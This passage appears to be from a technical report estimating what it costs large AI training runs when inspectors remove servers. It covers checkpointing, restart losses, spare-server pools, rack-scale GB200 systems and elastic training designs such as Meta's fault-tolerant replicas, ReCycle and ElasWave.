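| Best checkpoint interval | 7.8 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
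| Loss from restarts | 1.6% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Loss from repeated work | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Loss from checkpoint pauses | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Effective training time | 96% | 94% | 75% |

On the smaller run, restarts take up about as much time as repeated work and pauses combined, or slightly less. On the larger run, they take up about three times as much time as the other two combined. The larger run has six times as many servers that can fail, and each restart takes twice as long, so it loses twelve times as much time to restarts.

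These results leave out the time it takes to detect and trace a fault. On the smaller run at Llama 3's rate, each extra minute per failure would reduce effective training time by about half a percentage point. Slow checkpoints would reduce it more. Saving a checkpoint took about 5 minutes on the research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. With that pause, the best interval between checkpoints is 43 minutes, and effective training time falls from 94% to 77%. Kokolis and colleagues similarly find that a run on about 12,000 of their own GPUs would reach 90% only if the pause were cut to around 10 seconds or failures fell from 6.5 per 1,000 server-days to about 1.

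The formula is accurate only when u + Δt/2 is much shorter than the time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues found that it matched a simulation to within about 5%, even for large jobs on 8,000 GPUs. It also agreed fairly well with data from real jobs. But they had no reliable records of restart and checkpoint times, so they assumed 5 minutes for each, both in the formula and when analysing the real jobs. The comparison with real jobs therefore tests how they modelled failures and queues, but doesn't show how long a restart really takes.

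*MoFa* has a more exact expression for the best interval:

Δt = −w + √(w² + 2w·(1/(N·r) − u))

For the smaller run this gives 5.9 minutes instead of 6.1, which hardly matters. The difference is larger when restarts take up much of the time between failures. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, the best interval is 1.2 minutes, but the simpler formula gives 1.9.

### What a planned stop costs

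A planned stop takes less time than an unexpected failure because the operator can save a checkpoint just before halting the run and then has no work to repeat. On the smaller run, a planned stop takes 5.1 minutes, including the restart and one 6-second pause. An unexpected failure takes 8 minutes, or 11 to 24 minutes once ByteDance's typical times for detecting and tracing a fault are included. Wan and colleagues similarly count only the failover time when engineers restart a job on purpose, although some of those restarts repeat a few steps.

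Saving a checkpoint before the stop takes seconds, so the operator needs very little notice. If an inspector insisted on halting the run immediately, the operator would have to repeat about 3 minutes of work on average.

To include planned stops in the formula, let *s* be their number per day. The top line becomes

1 − N·r·(u + Δt/2) − *s*·u

At 5 minutes each, Llama 3's 47 planned stops would take up 0.3% of its 54 days, lowering the smaller run's effective training time from 94.1% to 93.8%. Inspection stops reduce effective training time in the same way.

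When ByteDance's engineers only want to change a job's code, they can shorten the planned stop by updating the code without rebuilding the software environment. This made recovery up to 11 times faster in tests on 16,384 GPUs. It would not shorten a stop for removing accelerators, because it works only if the job keeps the same machines.

The cost of a stop looks larger in accelerator-hours, because every accelerator in the run stands idle. Ten minutes costs

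16,384 × 10/60 = about 2,730 accelerator-hours on the smaller run

98,304 × 10/60 = 16,384 accelerator-hours on the larger run

With the assumed 5-minute restart, the smaller run would lose half as much. An eight-accelerator server that is away for 2 days misses only 384 accelerator-hours of work, while a 10-minute halt of the larger run to remove it wastes 43 times as much. A halt wastes about as much computing for fifty servers as for one, so inspectors can reduce the burden more by combining removals into fewer stops than by returning each server sooner.

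Measured against the whole run, one stop is still small. Ten minutes is 0.008% of 90 days.

### Saving a checkpoint at every step

Writing a checkpoint to shared storage is slow, so some newer systems keep recent copies in the memory of other servers in the run. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It places each backup outside the group of machines likely to fail together, so a restarted job doesn't have to fetch its state from remote storage.

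With a 20-second step, an unexpected failure would then mean repeating about 10 seconds of work instead of 3 minutes. On the smaller run at Llama 3's failure rate, effective training time would rise from 94% to 96%. Nearly all the remaining time lost to failures would come from restarts, which more frequent saving does not shorten.

FFTrainer also saves at every step. While the network is idle, it copies to a neighbouring server only the data that no other replica holds. If a server fails, its replacement gets that data from the neighbour and the rest from a healthy replica. Zhao and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% across four models. In the same tests, DeepSpeed and Megatron, two widely used training libraries, lengthened training by 23% to 110% while saving only every fifth step.

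A slowdown close to 3% would cancel the benefit on the smaller run, leaving effective training time at 94%. In separate tests on one small model, the slowdown was only about 1%, which would give 96%. If a restart also took 29 seconds, as it did on 128 GPUs, effective training time would be nearly 99%, and an inspection stop would use about 130 accelerator-hours. Nobody has shown a recovery that fast on thousands of accelerators. Zhao and colleagues simulated 32,768 workers connecting to FFTrainer's central controller. This took 14 seconds, compared with 11 for a single worker, but the simulated workers had no GPUs and were not training a model.

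Removing several servers at once can prevent recovery from memory, because FFTrainer loses a server's latest state if that server and the neighbour holding its copy go offline together. Independent failures rarely cause this. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 servers, recovery from memory would succeed 99.5% of the time over 12 hours. But if inspectors picked 50 of the smaller run's 2,048 servers at random, the chance that the sample would include at least one such pair is about 70%. If it did, the run would have to go back to its last full checkpoint in storage, which FFTrainer might write only every 500 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that could mean repeating up to 2.8 hours of work. An operator can avoid this by writing a full checkpoint to storage before shutting the servers down, so inspectors should allow time for it.

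### Whether failures limit the size of a run

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not stop training runs from growing. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that an ordinary synchronous run at about 100,000 GPUs would have an effective training time of only 44%. These results measure different losses, so they need not conflict.

Epoch AI's formula for the share of time lost is

L = c/t + g·λ·t/2

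where *c* is the time to save a checkpoint, *t* the interval between checkpoints, *g* the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate of one GPU. The two terms are checkpoint pauses and repeated work, as in the formula above. There is no term for restarts. Using Llama 3's record of about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, Epoch AI finds that the run lost 2.1% of its time. It calculates that a run of the same model would need about 70 million GPUs before saving a checkpoint took as long as the average time between failures. With copies in GPU memory the limit rises to about 560 million.

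Epoch AI estimates that recovery takes about 5 minutes, but leaves this out of the 2.1%. Even for Llama 3, a 5-minute restart every 3 hours takes 2.7% of the time, which is more than the entire 2.1%. At the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes. Pauses and repeated work would then take about 5% of the time, while restarts would take 17% at 5 minutes each or 33% at 10. With 10-minute restarts, a synchronous run on more than 300,000 GPUs would spend most of its time restarting, because the average time between failures would be shorter than a restart. With 5-minute restarts, this would happen above 600,000 GPUs.

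Epoch AI proposes that ready spares read their state directly from other GPUs' memory, which would speed up loading, but the other accelerators would still have to reconnect. Epoch AI expects a million-GPU cluster to have a failure every 3 minutes, and reconnecting took Meta longer than that at a tenth of the size. Epoch AI's analysis makes a good case that saving checkpoints will not limit the size of a run. The broader claim in its title holds only if operators stop restarting the whole run after each failure. Meta's fault-tolerant system avoids a full restart by letting the other replicas continue.

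Meta's 44%, which assumes a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes, has weaknesses of its own. It leaves out repeated work and checkpoint pauses, which would lower the figure. But it also treats failures as evenly spaced. If failures come at random, and can also strike during a restart and force it to begin again, the share of time left for training is

e^(−u·N·r) = e^(−10/18) = 57%

If servers failed only during training, with an average of 18 minutes of training before each failure, the share of time spent training would be 18/28, or 64%.

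The failure rate matters more than any of these assumptions. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, one every 51 minutes, Meta's method gives 80% and the other two give 82% and 84%. The 44% is therefore a pessimistic estimate for a synchronous run of this size, but even at 82% or 84%, the cluster would spend about a sixth of its time on restarts.

Failures during a restart also make inspection stops slightly longer. On the larger run, the chance that a new failure interrupts a 10-minute restart is 18% if failures come every 51 minutes on average, and 43% if they come every 18 minutes. Including the time for repeated restarts, a stop that should take 10 minutes would last about 11 minutes on average in the first case and 13 in the second.

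## Replacing removed servers with spares

The restart times of 5 and 10 minutes apply only if a replacement is ready when the run stops. Each spare kept ready is a server that could otherwise be training. The operator has to decide how many spares to hold, how many servers to give inspectors at once, and where in the data centre to keep the spares.

### Cold and warm replacement

In a cold replacement, the operator looks for a new server only after the run has stopped, and then prepares it from scratch. The server needs its software installed and, according to Zhao and colleagues, may also have to copy hundreds of gigabytes of training data and checkpoints for each GPU. Salpekar and colleagues found that the duration of the first training step after a cold restart was highly unpredictable, probably because the system had more to rebuild.

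A warm spare has done most of this beforehand. At ByteDance, each new spare checks its own hardware, installs its software and goes into a low-power sleep. Its training program has already run to a fixed point in the code and waits there for a signal from the central controller. The checks matter as much as the time saved. Wan and colleagues warn that a scheduler that has to choose machines quickly may pick a degraded one, which then causes another failure.

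Ordinary training software now supports warm spares too. NVIDIA's *Usage guide* for its fault-tolerant launcher, the program that starts training on each server, gives an example in which an operator requests eight servers for a job that needs six and keeps the other two on standby. The launcher still restarts every worker when one fails, so the spares shorten the interruption but don't prevent it.

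An inspected server can become a spare instead of returning to its old place in the run. In the experiments in *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, the replaced server becomes the next spare. If inspectors use the same arrangement, a returning server joins the pool of spares once it has passed its tests, and the run does not have to stop a second time to readmit it.

### ByteDance's pool

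Wan and colleagues estimate from past data the probability *p* that a machine fails on a given day. If N machines fail independently, the number X that fail in a day follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = *k*) = C(N, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* machines out of N. ByteDance sets the pool at the 99th percentile, the smallest number of spares that would cover 99% of days.

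For machines with 16 GPUs each, the method gives 2 spares for a job on 128 or 256 machines, 3 for 512 and 4 for 1,024. A failure rate of about 1.2 per 1,000 machines a day reproduces all four numbers. The number of spares grows more slowly than the job because the number of failures varies proportionally less in a larger group, so spares fall from 1.6% of the job's machine count to 0.4%.

ByteDance tested the pool of warm spares on 1,024 machines, or 16,384 GPUs. Its engineers simulated losing one to four machines, and also losing 32 at once, as when a network switch fails. They averaged the recovery times, weighting each case by its likelihood, with the switch failure fixed at 1%. Warm spares made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast, presumably compared with the slowest alternative, putting the whole job back in the scheduler's queue. In a separate test of code updates at the same size, requeueing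 took 768 seconds. If requeueing takes about as long after a removal, warm spares would cut recovery from nearly 13 minutes to about 70 seconds.

The average mostly reflects losses of one or two machines, and a small inspection would also remove that many. Removing fifty at once would be more like the switch failure. When a job loses more machines than there are spares in the pool, ByteDance's system uses the spares it has and prepares the remaining replacements from scratch. Training restarts only when the last one is ready.

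### How many spares failures require

At Llama 3's failure rate, the smaller reference run would average 7.8 interruptions a day. If every interruption removed one server, 14 spares would cover 98.6% of days and 15 would cover 99.4%, so ByteDance's method gives a pool of 15, or 0.7% of the run. Some interruptions are caused by software bugs and don't remove any hardware. If only the 78% that Meta attributed to hardware removed a server, 12 spares would be enough.

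| 99th-percentile pool, one server per interruption | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days | 10 | 41 |
| At Llama 3's rate of 3.8 | 15 | 63 |

These numbers assume that the operator refills the pool within a day. ByteDance can draw new machines from its large production platform, but a developer whose whole cluster is in one run would have to wait for repairs. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) simulated a cluster in which replacing failed hardware took 3 or 5 days, which they thought might be too short. With those replacement times and Llama 3's rate of hardware failures, the smaller run would have an average of 18 to 30 servers in repair and need 29 to 44 spares to cover 99% of days.

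A fixed pool of spares can also run short for weeks if failures rise. The larger research cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in its worst month. At that rate, the smaller run would need about 50 spares even with daily refills.

Small clusters need proportionally more spares. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* has 60 servers for training and 3 spares, a ratio of 5%. At its recorded failure rate, 3 spares would be enough on 99% of days even if each repair took 2 days.

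### How many more inspections require

Inspections add to the number of absent servers in a predictable way:

average number absent = servers removed per day × days out of service

If 20 servers are removed each month and each is away for the assumed 2 days, an average of 20/30 × 2 = 1.3 are absent at any time. Inspecting every server in the smaller run once in 90 days means removing 23 a day, which leaves about 46 absent.

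| Average number of servers absent | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 servers a month, 4 hours each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 servers a month, 2 days each | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Every server once in 90 days, 4 hours each | 3.8 | 23 |
| Every server once in 90 days, 2 days each | 46 | 273 |

The last row is 2.2% of either run, because each server is out of service for 2 of its 90 days. All the figures are proportional to that time, so a laboratory that kept servers for 4 days would double them.

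An operator who knows the timetable needs almost no safety margin. If inspectors remove twenty servers a month at even intervals, one leaves every 36 hours. Each is away for 48 hours, so at most two are absent at once and two spares are enough. If inspectors chose their times at random, the operator would need five spares, three more, to have enough 99% of the time.

Unless the operator bought replacements, permanently removing 20 servers a month would leave 60 missing by the end of the run, or 2.9% of the servers in the smaller run.

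Patel and Nishball put the price of an H100 server in 2025 at about $190,000, or $250,000 with its share of networking and storage. At the higher price, two extra spares would cost about $0.5 million and 46 would cost $11.5 million. The servers would still be usable after the 90 days, so only part of that sum would be a cost of the inspections.

### One at a time or in batches

Removing servers in batches stops the run less often, but each batch needs a spare for every server in it. The best batch size depends on what the spares do between inspections.

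Suppose first that the operator takes *b* servers out of a fixed cluster of N and keeps them idle for the whole run. The run loses *b*/N of its capacity. If inspectors examine K servers in total, there are K/*b* stops, each lasting the restart time *u*, in a run of length T. The cost is

*b*/N + K × *u* / (*b* × T)

which is smallest when *b* = √(K × *u* × N / T). For 60 servers in 90 days, this is about 2 on the smaller run and 7 or 8 on the larger.

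The batch size *b* also has a lower limit. If each server is away for time W and each batch leaves when the previous one returns, *b* must be at least K × W / T for the inspectors to finish on time. To inspect every server in the smaller run for 2 days each, they would need batches of at least 46.

The table applies this to the smaller run, with stops of 5 minutes and servers away for 2 days.

| Servers inspected in 90 days | Pattern | Stops | Stopped time | Spares | Capacity in reserve | Total cost |
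|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One every 36 hours | 60 | 0.23% | 2 | 0.10% | 0.33% |
| 60 | Two every 3 days | 30 | 0.12% | 2 | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 60 | Five every 7.5 days | 12 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.24% | 0.29% |
| 60 | Twenty a month | 3 | 0.01% | 20 | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| All 2,048 | 46 every 2 days | 45 | 0.17% | 46 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| All 2,048 | 158 a week | 13 | 0.05% | 158 | 7.7% | 7.8% |

Large batches take up more server time overall than single removals if the spares sit idle between inspections. A monthly batch of twenty saves nearly 5 hours of stops compared with single removals, but it requires twenty spare servers to be reserved for 90 days and used for only 6 of them.

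The ranking of the patterns changes if the spares do other work between inspections. Servers fail without warning, so spares for failures must always be ready, but the operator can prepare spares for an inspection after the inspectors announce it. Since installing a server's software takes up to about 14 minutes, an operator with half an hour's notice could probably take servers from a less important job, prepare them while the main run continued, and return them 2 days later. The share of capacity lost is then K × W / (N × T), whatever the batch size. For 60 servers on the smaller run this is 0.07%, and the monthly batch of twenty then has the lowest total loss in the table, at less than 0.1%.

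Under that arrangement, the missing capacity for one batch costs more than its stop when

*b* > *u* × N / W

For 2-day absences, returning servers sooner saves more than combining stops when more than 3 servers are removed from the smaller run, or more than 42 from the larger. For 4-hour checks, the thresholds are 42 and 512 servers. Below these thresholds, combining stops saves more.

Some spares may take no capacity from the run, because an operator can only add capacity in whole replicas. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 servers. The larger reference run uses 12,288 of them, and the remaining 212 are too few to form another replica, which needs 1,024 servers. They could provide the 41 spares needed for failures, leaving 171 to replace servers removed for inspection.

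### Borrowing the failure spares

A pool large enough for 99% of days has idle servers on most days. Inspectors could use some of these, but the operator would then be short of spares more often. The next table assumes that the smaller run has 15 spares and refills the pool daily. It also assumes that interruptions occur at Llama 3's rate and that the run loses a server at each one.

| Spares lent to inspections throughout the run | Left for failures | Days in 90 when failures exceed the spares left |
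|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 7 | 46 |

Lending two spares, enough for twenty inspections a month, adds about two days of shortage over the whole run. If the operator can find a server elsewhere, each shortage means a cold replacement. Two cold replacements, at 14 minutes each, would lengthen the run by 0.02%, which is less than the cost of holding two extra spares. Lending eight spares would cause a shortage on half the days of the run.

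The risk is much greater if the operator has no servers outside the run and its spare pool. A shortage then lasts until a server returns from repair or inspection, and the run must pause or continue with one fewer replica.

The pool must also cover cases where several machines are removed at once. When a ByteDance job hangs and the faulty machine is hard to identify, the system removes every machine in the suspect pipeline, typically eight in a 9,600-GPU job, although only one or two are usually faulty. Wan and colleagues report that this method resolved 15 incidents in the three-month job and 9 in the one-month job, or roughly one every six days and one every three days. In the smaller reference run, a pipeline spans 16 servers, so an operator using ByteDance's method would need 16 replacements at once, one more than the entire pool.

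Inspectors and operators could agree to postpone removals when the pool of spare servers falls below a set number, as Meta does with its maintenance trains. But an operator could then avoid inspections by keeping few spares, so the agreement would also have to set a minimum size for the pool.

### A spare in the wrong place

A replacement also has to be close to the servers it works with. In Meta's network, a message between GPUs in different racks of the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. It takes 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Links between zones and buildings also have less capacity, and the servers together could send 2.8 times as much data as those links can carry. Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep all the servers of a replica in one zone or building, so that only the gradients exchanged between replicas cross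 the longer links.

A spare from another building would put part of a replica's internal traffic on those links. Much of each step is computation, so the step would take less than 30 times as long, but even a small delay would hold up every server at every step until someone moved the work to a closer machine. A badly placed spare could slow the run for weeks, far longer than the minutes a stop lasts. A 1% slowdown loses as much time as a 10-minute stop in less than 17 hours.

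Keeping spares close to the servers they replace means dividing the pool, which increases the total number of spares needed. If we assume that each of the larger run's 12 replicas has its own zone and spares, each replica loses an average of 2.4 servers a day at the rate given in 2.3 and needs 7 spares to cover 99% of days. The run then needs 84 spares in total, compared with 41 in a shared pool.

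The choice of servers to inspect also affects whether local spares can replace them. Fifty servers picked at random from the larger run would include about four from each replica, which local spares could probably replace. If inspectors took all fifty from one replica, it would need many times as many spares as it has, while spares in the other zones stayed idle.

### Racks of 72 accelerators

In newer rack-scale systems, a technician removes a part smaller than an ordinary server, but a larger group of GPUs has to work together. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes a GB200 rack with 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs, and nine switch trays. Connectors at the back of each tray join all 72 GPUs into a single domain through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

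Developers use such a domain to split each layer of a model across more GPUs than one server holds. If one GPU fails, the others that share its layers can't continue as before. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that with layers split across 64 GPUs, a cluster of about 32,000 falls to 94% availability when 0.1% of its GPUs have failed. This is because 33 failed GPUs, each in a different group of 64, idle about 2,100. They also estimate that maintaining the full batch size at all times would take 2,500 spare GPUs, equal to 7.6% of those in use.

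Removing a tray for inspection would have the same effect, since taking out four accelerators would idle 64. A spare tray elsewhere in the data centre wouldn't help, because it is outside the NVLink domain. The replacement has to be in the same rack, or the operator has to replace the whole domain.

Cloud companies already keep spares inside the domain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out GB200 systems of 18 four-GPU servers, which it calls UltraServers. AWS's *Reserve Flexible Training Plans for ML workloads* recommends keeping one of the 18 servers as a spare and warns that recovery may be slower without one. AWS's software can replace either a failed server with the spare or the entire UltraServer. Customers have to rent whole UltraServers, so keeping a spare doesn't change the price, but it takes 5.6% of the GPUs out of training.

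NVIDIA's launcher has a setting for the same purpose. The operator sets the minimum number of servers per domain, and the launcher leaves out any domain with fewer. If training uses 16 of a rack's 18 trays, or 64 GPUs, the rack can lose two trays and continue after a restart. If it loses a third tray, the launcher leaves out the remaining 15 as well.

Inspectors would therefore need to spread their sample across racks. A version of the smaller reference run with 64 accelerators training in each rack would have 256 racks and 4,608 trays. If inspectors picked 50 trays at random, the chance that three or more came from the same rack, too many for its spares to replace, would be roughly one in five. With only one spare per rack, two trays from the same rack would be too many, and that would almost certainly happen. Taking at most one tray per rack in each batch would avoid the problem in either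 case.

With that limit, spares inside the racks could support a great deal of inspection. Inspectors could remove each rack's 18 trays in turn, for 2 days each, and finish in 36 days. If they did this in all 256 racks at the same time, the run would need 18 stops of 5 minutes each, or about 90 minutes in total. One of the two spares in each rack would remain for failures. Labour, rather than spares, would limit inspection. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, checking 1,024 accelerators every 2 days would take well over 100 inspectors.

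Removing a tray also unplugs it from the copper backplane that carries the NVLink connections. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that this backplane was still unreliable after long factory and site testing, and that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor. Frequent removals could plausibly damage connectors or leave them badly seated. A spare tray would not fix a fault in the rack itself.

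The operator would then have to replace all 72 accelerators, as it would if inspectors sealed or removed a whole rack. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 rack costs about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. If inspectors took each of the 256 racks away for 2 days once in 90 days, about six would be away at any time, so the operator would need roughly $23 million of spare racks.

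## Continuing to train while servers are missing

When the spares run out, an ordinary synchronous run must wait for a server to come back, while an elastic run continues without it. Even when a spare is ready, an elastic run can lose less time swapping it in. Elastic designs differ mainly in how many healthy servers sit idle for each missing server.

### Dropping and restoring a replica

Meta built its fault-tolerant system around the replica. The accelerators inside a replica exchange data constantly, using a standard NVIDIA library that can't change its list of members. Replicas only have to exchange gradients with each other, so Meta had to replace only that exchange. In its version, the servers' CPUs open or close connections and keep track of which replicas are present, while the GPUs move the data.

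If a server fails in the middle of a step, the other replicas stop waiting for it after 60 seconds. In each of them, one GPU then checks whether the rest finished exchanging gradients. If they all did, the replica updates its model and moves on. Otherwise, it discards its gradients and repeats the step. Any replica left a step behind catches up in the same way as one returning from repair.

Catching up is difficult because the model changes every 20 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues solve this with a gradient of zero. Before step *n*, each replica reports the number of its next step, and those with the highest number count as healthy. While they train on step *n*, the returning replica copies the state of the model as it stood after step *n* − 1 from the memory of healthy servers. It has processed no data, so it contributes zero to the sum of the gradients:

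G = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₁ + 0

All 12 replicas start from the same state and apply the same G, so they hold identical models after step *n*. The healthy replicas wait only if the copying takes longer than the step.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tested the system once at full size, training a model with several trillion parameters on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100 GPUs each, spread across four buildings. Each GPU worked at about the same speed when the run had 12 replicas, after it dropped to 11, and after it returned to 12.

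Killing one replica stopped the run for about 3 minutes, and its return stalled the run for about another 100 seconds, partly because the first step after a restart was slow. The two stalls add up to nearly 5 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give a total of about 3, compared with 10 for a full restart. Their total holds only if two later fixes work as expected. A software bug and a feature that smooths sudden changes in power use had each added 45 seconds to the first stall. Without those delays, the first stall should last about 1.5 minutes, but Meta had not repeated the test when it published the results.

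Assuming a failure every 18 minutes, a 3-minute stall and 7 more minutes on 11 replicas, effective training time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints the inner fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%. This is evidently a misprint for 11/12, since 11 of the 12 replicas are working. With the stalls Meta measured, the result is 72%, still far above the 44% for full restarts. If failures came every 51 minutes, as the record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, the two figures would be 93% and 90%.

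### Training on a changing amount of data

Dropping a replica changes the training as well as slowing it. With 11 of 12 replicas, each step uses a twelfth less data, so the gradient is noisier. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, may then be too high.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs by training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. They saw no distinguishable difference in overall training progress, measured by the model's error in predicting text and its results on four external test sets. Progress fluctuated more over short periods, especially with three replicas missing. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas present (0.96 for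 11 of 12 replicas) reduced the fluctuation.

These models were hundreds of times smaller than the one in the full-size test, which was too short to measure final quality. Salpekar and colleagues concede that extrapolating from them is questionable, but argue that developers routinely choose settings on small models because nobody can afford repeated full-size runs. That argument is fair for brief absences but weaker for long ones, since a 2-day absence at 20 seconds a step lasts 8,640 steps, more than twice the longest they tested.

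Other designs keep the amount of data per step constant. *ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the missing server's share to its counterparts in other replicas. If three replicas each process two examples at a time and one drops out, the other two process three each, and the total remains six. Each step then takes longer, but the learning rate needs no adjustment.

### What elastic training saves in an inspection

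In an inspection, the operator knows which replica will lose a server, so the run doesn't need to spend 60 seconds noticing. The replica could leave between two steps. By Meta's breakdown, reconnecting the others should take a few seconds, and the later return would still cost about 100. If a spare is ready and the replica takes 10 minutes to restart with it, the larger reference run loses

1.75 + 8.25 × 1/12 = 2.4 minutes

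of output, compared with 10 for a full restart. This is a calculation, since Meta tested only a sudden loss. Ten minutes is probably too long for restarting a single replica, which has far fewer connections to rebuild.

Operators already handle planned server removals at much shorter notice than inspectors would probably give. According to *LiveR* (2026), cloud companies reclaim discounted machines with about 2 minutes' warning. Most production systems still respond by stopping training and restarting it with the new number of servers.

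Elastic training shortens the stop but doesn't remove the need for spares, because without a spare the replica is absent for as long as the server is. In a 2-day absence, the larger run loses 4 hours of output, as much as it would lose in 24 ten-minute restarts. An ordinary synchronous run with a spare would need only one restart. The elastic run without a spare therefore does worse once the server has been away for more than about 2 hours, and it would lose 20 minutes of output even in a 4-hour check in place. On the smaller run, where a replica is 1/128 of capacity and a restart takes 5 minutes, the threshold is nearly 11 hours.

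Spares matter even more when inspectors take several servers. If they picked twenty at random from the larger run, the average number of replicas affected would be

12 × (1 − (11/12)²⁰) = 9.9

Without spares, the run would be down to about two replicas for 2 days and would lose roughly 40 hours. With twenty spares in the right places, about ten replicas would restart at once. Removing the batch would then set the run back 8.6 minutes, hardly less than stopping the whole run would.

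Taking all twenty servers from one replica would disable no more of the run than taking one, but it would probably exhaust that replica's local spares and could leave it with unfinished data. Meta requires the run to use each batch exactly once, so a returning replica resumes its own data where it stopped. Salpekar and colleagues find that this seldom matters, because failures affect the replicas about equally. But a replica that inspectors kept out for 2 days would still have about 2 days of data left when the others finished, unless the operator divided that data among them.

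### Google's smaller units

Google's elastic system drops a "slice" of TPUs when a fault occurs. *Gemini 2.5* reports that each interruption loses tens of seconds of training, compared with 10 minutes or more waiting for healthy machines without elasticity. The run continues at around 97% of full speed while the slice recovers. On those figures, a 2-day absence would lose 3% of 48 hours, or 1.4 hours, about a third of the loss in Meta's layout.

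The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time was spent reconfiguring, and the other half was lost to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Each half would come to about 3 days in a 90-day run. Assuming each reconfiguration takes 30 seconds, the first half corresponds to four reconfigurations an hour, which fits Google's account of several hardware interruptions an hour. The second half is more worrying for inspections, because even if most removals stop training for only seconds, an occasional one could stop it for much longer.

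Google also keeps spare hardware. *Gemini*, its report on the first Gemini models, describes keeping a few cubes (blocks of TPUs) in each large group as standbys and for rolling maintenance. On the newer Ironwood system, four jobs of 32 cubes each can run at once with 16 cubes left over as substitutes, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. These spares make up 11% of the cubes and could cover many inspections if they were not already replacing failed cubes.

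### Sharing out the missing server's work

Dropping a replica or slice idles many healthy accelerators. *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one failed server takes 280 GPUs out of a 530-billion-parameter model's training run and slows the run by about 11%. The paper's alternative uses servers at the same pipeline stage in other replicas, which hold the same layers as the missing server. The server before the missing one sends its micro-batches, the small pieces into which a pipeline divides a batch, to these counterparts, which pass their results to the next server in the original chain. Every piece of data still goes through every layer, so the mathematics of the step does not change.

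The counterparts do the extra work in gaps in their schedule. In a common schedule with *p* stages, each server is idle for 3 × (*p* − 1) time slots per step while the pipeline fills and empties, and one micro-batch needs three slots. For Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, with 16 stages and 64 replicas, Gandhi and colleagues calculate

3 × 15 × 64 = 2,880 idle slots, enough for 960 micro-batches

With 2,048 micro-batches in a batch, each server normally handles 32, so the gaps could fit the work of 30 missing servers. But the gaps fall at the start and end of a step, while most of the extra work arrives in the middle. ReCycle therefore postpones the part of each gradient calculation that no other server is waiting for.

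*Oobleck* (2023) describes an earlier system that prepares pipeline layouts for different numbers of servers before training begins. When servers are lost, it rebuilds the pipelines from these layouts and copies any missing layers from another replica. It can do this without a restart as long as enough servers remain for a minimum number of replicas, but a pipeline with fewer servers may slow the others down.

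In a 6-hour test on 32 GPUs, Gandhi and colleagues removed one GPU every 30 minutes while training a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Training ran at an average of 66% of full speed with ReCycle and 52% with Oobleck, although more than 80% of the GPUs were present on average. An inspection would cause much smaller losses. In simulations of up to 1,536 GPUs, training with ReCycle slowed by no more than 1% when 1% of the GPUs were missing.

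Kang and colleagues object that newer pipeline schedules have few gaps, so the extra work soon creates a bottleneck or fills the counterparts' memory. Their system, ElasWave, also moves layers between stages to spread the load and raises the clock speed of any stage that still lags. They tested it on 12 servers with 96 Huawei accelerators. When training a 34-billion-parameter model with one server missing, ElasWave was 60% faster than dropping a replica and 35% faster than ReCycle, which ran out of memory when three servers were missing. Using more servers explains only part of the 60% gain. Dropping one of the three replicas leaves 8 servers at work, and ElasWave can use at most 11, which would make it 38% faster.

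If rerouting worked as well as the ReCycle simulations suggest, removing one server from the smaller reference run for 2 days would lose only that server's share of the work, about 84 seconds of output, instead of the 22 minutes lost with a whole replica. Rerouting would be harder on the larger run, because Meta's replicas were spread over several buildings and, as Salpekar and colleagues point out, pipelines that cross buildings may lose efficiency to slow links.

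In rack-scale systems, dozens of GPUs share each layer. Arfeen and colleagues propose that when some of those GPUs are missing, the layer be divided again among the rest. If inspectors removed a tray of four from a group of 64, for example, the other 60 could keep working. The affected replica would normally run more slowly, but the researchers find that racks able to give extra power to a few GPUs could nearly eliminate the slowdown. The method can't help if inspectors take an eight-GPU server that holds a whole stage.

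Lee and colleagues also give each group some of the other groups' data, so the gradient can still be computed when a group drops out. This takes two to three times as much computation. That may be worthwhile for a run that would otherwise spend most of its time restarting, but it would be a lot of extra computation just to accommodate inspections.

### Loosening the synchronisation

All the designs above combine gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, large groups of accelerators called learners train separately for H steps before they combine their results. With M learners, each sends the difference between its model H steps ago, θ(*t* − H), and its model now, θ(*t*). The system averages these differences,

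Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θₘ(*t* − H) − θₘ(*t*))

and uses Δ like a gradient to update a shared model. In the original version, every learner still had to wait for the slowest.

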